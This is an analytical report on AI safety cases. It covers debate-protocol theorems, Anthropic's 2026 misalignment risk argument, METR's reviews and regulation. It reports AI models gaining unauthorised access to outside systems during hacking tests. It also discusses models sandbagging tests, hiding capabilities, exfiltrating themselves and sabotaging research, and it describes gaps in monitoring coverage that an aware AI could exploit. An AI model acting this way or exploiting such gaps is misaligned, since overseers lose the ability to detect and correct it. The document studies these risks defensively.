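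### What the debate theorem proves

When the safety case came out in May 2025, the proof for prover-estimator debate had not yet been published. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) published it the next month in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Their main theorem had an error caused by how they defined stability, and a revision dated July 2026 corrects it.

In the corrected version, an argument has stability s if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most p, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most s × p. The paper calls this number ρ, which is unrelated to Christiano's ρ. Suppose two-thirds of studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most do. Flipping the majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so s is 4. A proof with 100 essential steps has an s of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step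 could make the proof wrong every time.

The theorem applies to debates with d levels. If the debaters are close enough to an equilibrium, and the prover can nearly always find a stable argument and answer its subclaims, then the prover's answers are correct on more than a share 1 − 5e of questions. Both the distance from equilibrium and the share of questions on which those conditions fail can be at most about

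> e / s^(d+1)

With e = 1%, s = 4 and five levels, the theorem guarantees that more than 95% of answers are correct, but the limit on distance from equilibrium is about one in 410,000. With ten levels it is about one in 420 million. Real training is unlikely to get that close to an equilibrium, and nobody has a way to confirm that it has. The estimator in the proof would also need a circuit with more than 10^22 parts for five levels and ten subclaims at each, even ignoring constants. A trained estimator might use much less computation, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

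In this theorem, "correct" only means agreeing with an oracle that supplies human judgments, and the 95% is an average over a fixed distribution of questions. The result therefore supports a bound on the first term in the inequality above, the disagreement with M, but not on the second.

The protocol handles instability safely. If every honest argument for an answer is unstable, the prover gets a low reward, so the protocol rejects some true claims but doesn't reward false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can therefore use the prover's average reward to check whether training has worked. But this check assumes that the estimator is playing close to its best. If the estimator holds back, the prover can earn a high reward for wrong answers, so the check also depends on an exploration guarantee.

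In June 2026, shortly before the date of the revised proof, Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments and that no existing method of this kind provably works at scale. He also said that current models can exchange only a couple of arguments before their accuracy drops sharply, whereas people can debate for hours. Experiments on today's models may therefore be weak evidence about the long debates the theory describes. The proof makes his claim about provable methods more precise, but no one has confirmed that the conditions it needs hold for any real system.

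### Errors that human judges share

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), which shares three authors with the safety case, gives further reasons to worry about human judgment. It argues that AI agents could produce misleading safety research without intending to deceive. Much of this research involves deciding what an experiment implies about a future system, and people often make predictable mistakes about this. An agent trained for human approval learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are those they tend to miss.

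If the judges share a blind spot about a serious danger, training will teach the agent the same blind spot. This weakens the suggestion in Buhl and colleagues' safety case that people might make fewer errors where errors matter most, so that the agent's remaining mistakes would be harmless.

Evidence is also hard to combine when its errors may share a cause. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new AI system is not scheming, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is about 10%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of debate can't reliably recombine evidence that is correlated in this way.

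Prover-estimator debate partly accounts for such links between subclaims, because the estimator gives their joint probability at each step. But the theorem assumes that every subclaim has a definite answer that human judgment can ultimately settle. Human judgment may fail on questions such as whether ten experiments share a hidden flaw.

### Keeping the error rate down in use

For the third claim, the agent keeps learning while it works. Any action can be debated, with a question such as "is this the right next action?", and the company retrains the agent after every k actions. If the research questions change, the agent may do worse for a while, but it faces the same pressure towards honesty as before. Bowkis and colleagues agree that online learning is a promising way to handle distribution shift.

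However, retraining only pulls the agent back towards the judges' verdicts. If the judges misunderstand a new research topic, retraining teaches the agent their mistake. The third claim therefore requires the evidence about human judgment to hold for deployment questions as well as training questions.

Buhl and colleagues give a version of Christiano's bound that allows for an imperfect objective:

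> shortfall ≤ constant × (ρk√T + ρε′T)

The first term is the loss from adapting, and the second is the loss from errors that remain in equilibrium. With ρ = 1, k = 10, ε′ = 1% and a million decisions, both terms are 10,000 if we ignore constants, or 1% of what is at stake. After 100 million decisions, the first has fallen to 0.1%, but the second is still 1%. Retraining cannot reduce the second term, because it comes from the training objective.

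### How many errors can the deployment tolerate?

The fourth claim treats each remaining error as if a hostile agent had chosen it to do as much harm as possible. Buhl and colleagues argue that successful sabotage would still take at least Z bad actions, and that the agent is unlikely to take that many in one run. The company's security and regular resets are supposed to make Z large and stop the agent from building up errors over several runs.

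Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The expected number of errors is ten. If errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more is about one in 10^19. But errors can cluster without changing the average rate. An agent that made no errors in four runs out of five and 50 in the fifth would have the same average, and it could succeed at sabotage in a fifth of its runs. To rule this out, the company needs a limit on errors within each run, which is a stronger guarantee than the debate theorem's limit on average error over questions.

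As a final check, a version of the model trained as a checker debates each paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate has a 10% chance of passing a false paper, five independent debates would all pass only one false paper in 100,000. But if the paper exploits a blind spot that the debaters or judges share, all five debates may pass it. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with using several versions of a program, because the versions might fail together.

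Resets also may not prevent all coordination, because copies of the same model could make matching choices without exchanging messages. And a paper can be misleading even if every sentence in it is true. These are both claims about the deployment, so a better theorem about debate wouldn't settle them.

### When one error is too many

In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim is false by definition, because a few errors can cause an unacceptable outcome. The third claim also fails, because retraining comes after the harm. An agent could behave well throughout training and then take one disastrous action before retraining could correct it. The developer would need evidence that the agent hadn't been waiting for such a chance, and the sketch doesn't provide any.

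Buhl and colleagues suggest applying the debate to candidate actions before the agent takes them, so that training can correct a bad proposal before it does harm. This could help repair the third claim, but some bad actions would still pass, so it would only partly repair the fourth. For exploration guarantees, they want methods for finding situations in which a model would behave badly, and they hope the same methods could produce realistic tests of high-stakes behaviour. They say they are far from confident that either idea will work.

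The research agent may be closer to a high-stakes setting than the sketch suggests. Buhl and colleagues hope to use systems like it for alignment research that makes later, more dangerous systems safe. The data centre can contain the agent, but the agent's papers are meant to influence decisions outside. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. If a single paper could lead to such a deployment, ρ is large for that paper, however many routine results the agent gets right.

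## What deployment decisions rest on in 2026

The debate safety case is a sketch for a hypothetical research agent. For released models, developers and outside reviewers rely on limits to what a model can do, tests of how it behaves, monitoring of its use and expert judgement. No published decision about these models appears to rely on a regret bound, a PAC or conformal bound, a Bayesian harm bound or a formal proof about the model's behaviour.

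### The evidence developers use

The simplest safety argument is that a model can't carry out a dangerous plan, whatever its goals. When a developer can't make this argument, it may delay a release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because the company couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities.

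Companies set thresholds for such abilities in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one for AI that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's description of it as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". This numerical threshold measures the speed of research, not the probability of harm. Anthropic treats it as a possible early warning.

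Behavioural tests come closest to the statistical bounds. In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to predict a model's behaviour before release by simulating its deployment. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the method could not predict the rate of behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Like the forecasts of rare failures by Jones and colleagues, these predictions depend on deployment resembling the simulation.

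Developers monitor models for bad behaviour during use, including use by their own staff. Experts then have to combine all this evidence, and sometimes their judgement has to replace tests that are no longer informative. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. Its models had nearly reached the top of the relevant tests, so the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the argument did not adequately support the conclusion.

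### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains one of the most detailed public arguments that a frontier model is safe enough to use. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model called Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. In one section, Anthropic considers whether a misaligned model could deliberately cause a catastrophe and lists eight ways this might happen, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself to computers outside the company.

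Anthropic considers misalignment it already knows about separately from misalignment it hasn't found. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, which means that it appears in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, which means that it appears only in particular ones. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lays out, the expected harm from each kind is a product:

> probability that the misalignment exists × harm it would then cause × share of that harm nobody prevents

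Mowshowitz points out that such formulas are accounting identities. They hold in any world, as does the division of loss into the best rule's loss plus regret, so the conclusion depends entirely on the numbers used. Anthropic mostly supplies ratings such as "low" and "very unlikely", and supports them with eight claims. For each claim, the table adds an assumption it needs, in this report's wording.

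| Claim | Main support | Assumption about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Poor results in tests of hidden reasoning and disguised action | Models show their full ability in the tests |
| Known misalignment does little harm | Bad behaviour seen so far mostly served the assigned task | Cases that nobody has seen are no worse |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, training experiments and alignment tests | New models resemble old ones, and serious misalignment would have shown |
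| Unknown context-dependent misalignment does little expected harm | Similar evidence, plus the number of steps a catastrophe would require | Models can't complete all the steps |
| Safeguards would probably stop harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring, and the need for repeated attempts | Attempts occur where monitors can see them, and people respond in time |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop harm from pervasive misalignment | Limited covert capabilities | Safeguards work against a flaw that earlier tests missed |
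| The eight pathways cover the main dangers | Expert analysis of threats | No serious pathway is missing |
| Deliberately engineered misalignment is a low risk | Difficulty, and a lack of people with a motive | Nobody with the skill wants to do it, or causes worse effects than intended |

The claim about covert capabilities matters most. Anthropic defines these capabilities as a model's ability to "intentionally undermine the various oversight mechanisms we rely on". If models lack this ability, seeing no misalignment is good evidence that there is little of it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

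By Bayes' rule, how much a clean test result lowers the probability that a model is misaligned depends on how likely the test was to expose misalignment. Suppose there is a 10% chance before testing that a model is seriously misaligned, and that testing would expose a misaligned model 90% of the time. If testing finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. But if the model can hide well enough that testing would expose it only 20% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

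Testing for covert capabilities is also partly circular. A model that is good at hiding its abilities might deliberately do badly on a test of hiding, and it might recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic lists both possibilities among the limitations of its argument. Mowshowitz thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now, but he doubts the evidence for it and expects it to become less true.

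### Would anyone notice?

Several of the claims assume that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. In 2026 the company published evidence against this.

During some hacking tests, a configuration error gave Claude models access to the real internet, although their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. In four cases, the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a July scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these incidents. The scan missed some transcripts with internet access, and in August staff collecting material for METR found the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

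The wider search is reassuring about incidents of this kind. The delay matters more for the safety argument, because these models hadn't tried to evade monitoring and the transcripts were available all along. The argument about known misalignment had another gap, because when Anthropic published the report, it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's test in which Mythos 5 attacked an unrelated software project.

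Another part of Anthropic's argument that safeguards would prevent harm is that a misaligned model would probably have to try several times, monitors could see many of the attempts, and at least one would probably raise an alarm. If monitoring has a one-in-eight chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 74% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts and a 98% chance of catching at least one of 30.

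These odds no longer apply if the model can choose attempts that are less likely to be caught. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of its internal monitoring, which has gaps that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict. One monitor checks a quarter of the potentially important actions by common coding agents. A filter then tries to remove false alarms, but in two evaluations it also removed most of the real alarms. Researchers read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, they didn't mention the known gaps, which is mild evidence that the models couldn't exploit those gaps.

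A safeguard can also be off without anyone knowing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Any estimate of the filters' accuracy did not apply to the conversations held there during that period.

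### METR's review

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess agreed with Anthropic's rating of low risk, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

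A reader can consistently accept the conclusion and reject much of the argument, because a misaligned model may still be unable to cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic and colleagues doubted that Anthropic had shown the formula's first factor to be small, and relied mainly on the second.

The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither. The reviewers didn't change their conclusions during the publication process.

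METR had much more access for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that might help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, so another group of experts could have reached a different view from the same documents.

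*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the whole field has this problem. The field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over the next few months.

### When models become more capable

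Limited capability is a good reason to think a particular model is safe, but this reason gets weaker as models improve. A more capable model may be better at hiding its misalignment, carrying out a harmful plan, and getting past safeguards, so all three factors in Anthropic's formula can rise together.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being secretly misaligned. If it is, there is a 5% chance that it can carry out a catastrophic plan and a 20% chance that nobody stops it. The overall risk is then 0.01%. If these three probabilities rise to 8%, 30% and 50% for a later model, the risk is 1.2%, 120 times as high, although no single probability has risen more than eightfold.

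Anthropic's risk ratings have risen. In February it rated the risk from misalignment as very low. In April it described the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. By August the misalignment rating was low. Mowshowitz notes that these words have no strict definitions, so nobody can compare "low" with a ceiling such as one in ten million a year. He would have been inclined to choose "medium".

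It is also getting harder to tell how capable a model is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded this in November from METR's tests of public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In August Anthropic admitted it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

In a newer test, models try to find the causes of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 succeeded on 50.3% of the problems and Model 2 on 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early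 warning threshold. A model that can diagnose a fault in a training system can probably also think of ways to introduce one, although the test wasn't designed to measure sabotage.

A model's behaviour could change suddenly too. A model that understands the consequences of getting caught might not attempt anything until it expects to succeed, so a long record without attempts is weak evidence of what it will do once it can succeed. Anthropic also lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation.

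Anthropic now reviews a new model before using it widely inside the company. For Model 2, it first allowed limited use in places with better controls. But this review is much shorter than the full one and consists mainly of discussions among senior people. Most of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model, and relying on them assumes that the last stages of training don't add a dangerous ability or goal.

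### Risk added to what already exists

Developers sometimes judge a model by how much risk it adds beyond that of the models already available. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax some safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI may do so only if the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and it must keep stronger safeguards than the other developer. The test in Meta's February 2025 framework is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, and the answer depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic's August report estimates both the absolute risk and the added risk.

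There is a reasonable argument for this standard. A company controls only its own releases, and withholding a model does little good if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But added risk is a relative measure:

> total risk = risk from what already exists + added risk

Suppose ten suppliers sell the same precursor and none checks its customers. Each can truthfully argue that its own sales add no risk, because a buyer it refused would go to one of the other nine. But if all ten refused, the buyer would get nothing, so together they make the danger possible.

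The baseline can also rise over time. If existing models create a 5% yearly chance of a disaster and each new release adds 0.1 percentage points, 50 releases raise the total to 10%. Every release would pass a rule that allows an increase of up to 0.1 points over the models available at the time. Such a rule can help a company judge whether its own release makes things worse, but it can't show that the total risk is acceptable.

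### What the law requires

The first American laws on frontier AI mainly require developers to publish their procedures and report problems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and respect whistleblower protections. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the act applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million.

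Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

None of these laws appears to set a maximum probability of harm or to require a formal proof. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These figures determine which harms a framework must address, but they don't limit how likely those harms can be. An auditor can check whether a company followed its procedures, but if the company's standard is only that risk be "low", the auditor has no numerical limit to test the result against.

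The developer also writes the framework. Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February as "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems". In an exchange reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that this version drops the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. He also criticises a separate "frontier compliance framework" for having no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

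### Numerical targets in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators set numerical limits based on experience. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on aircraft systems, AMC 25.1309, starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, or about one per ten million flight hours. The guidance assumes that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divides this rate equally among them, which limits each to one per billion flight hours.

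The assumption of 100 failures is arbitrary. Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't confirm such a low failure rate for software, so certification of aircraft software depends on strict development procedures. But airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so regulators can at least check whether the overall accident rate is near the target.

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a nuclear plant should increase a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death by no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. That risk was about one in 2,000 a year, so the limit was about one in two million a year. The standard limits the plant's absolute risk because it is set relative to a measured accident rate. Nobody has similarly measured the catastrophic risk from existing AI models.

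Operating records can also show that a calculation was too optimistic. US regulators have used a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Engineers can check their models against this rate, though it doesn't give the risk for any particular plant because designs and countries differ.

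That record took decades to collect, and many reactors kept the same basic design during that time. A frontier model may be in use for only a few months before a more capable one replaces it. The old model may have been safe only because it couldn't do much damage, so even a perfect safety record for it would be weak evidence about the new one.
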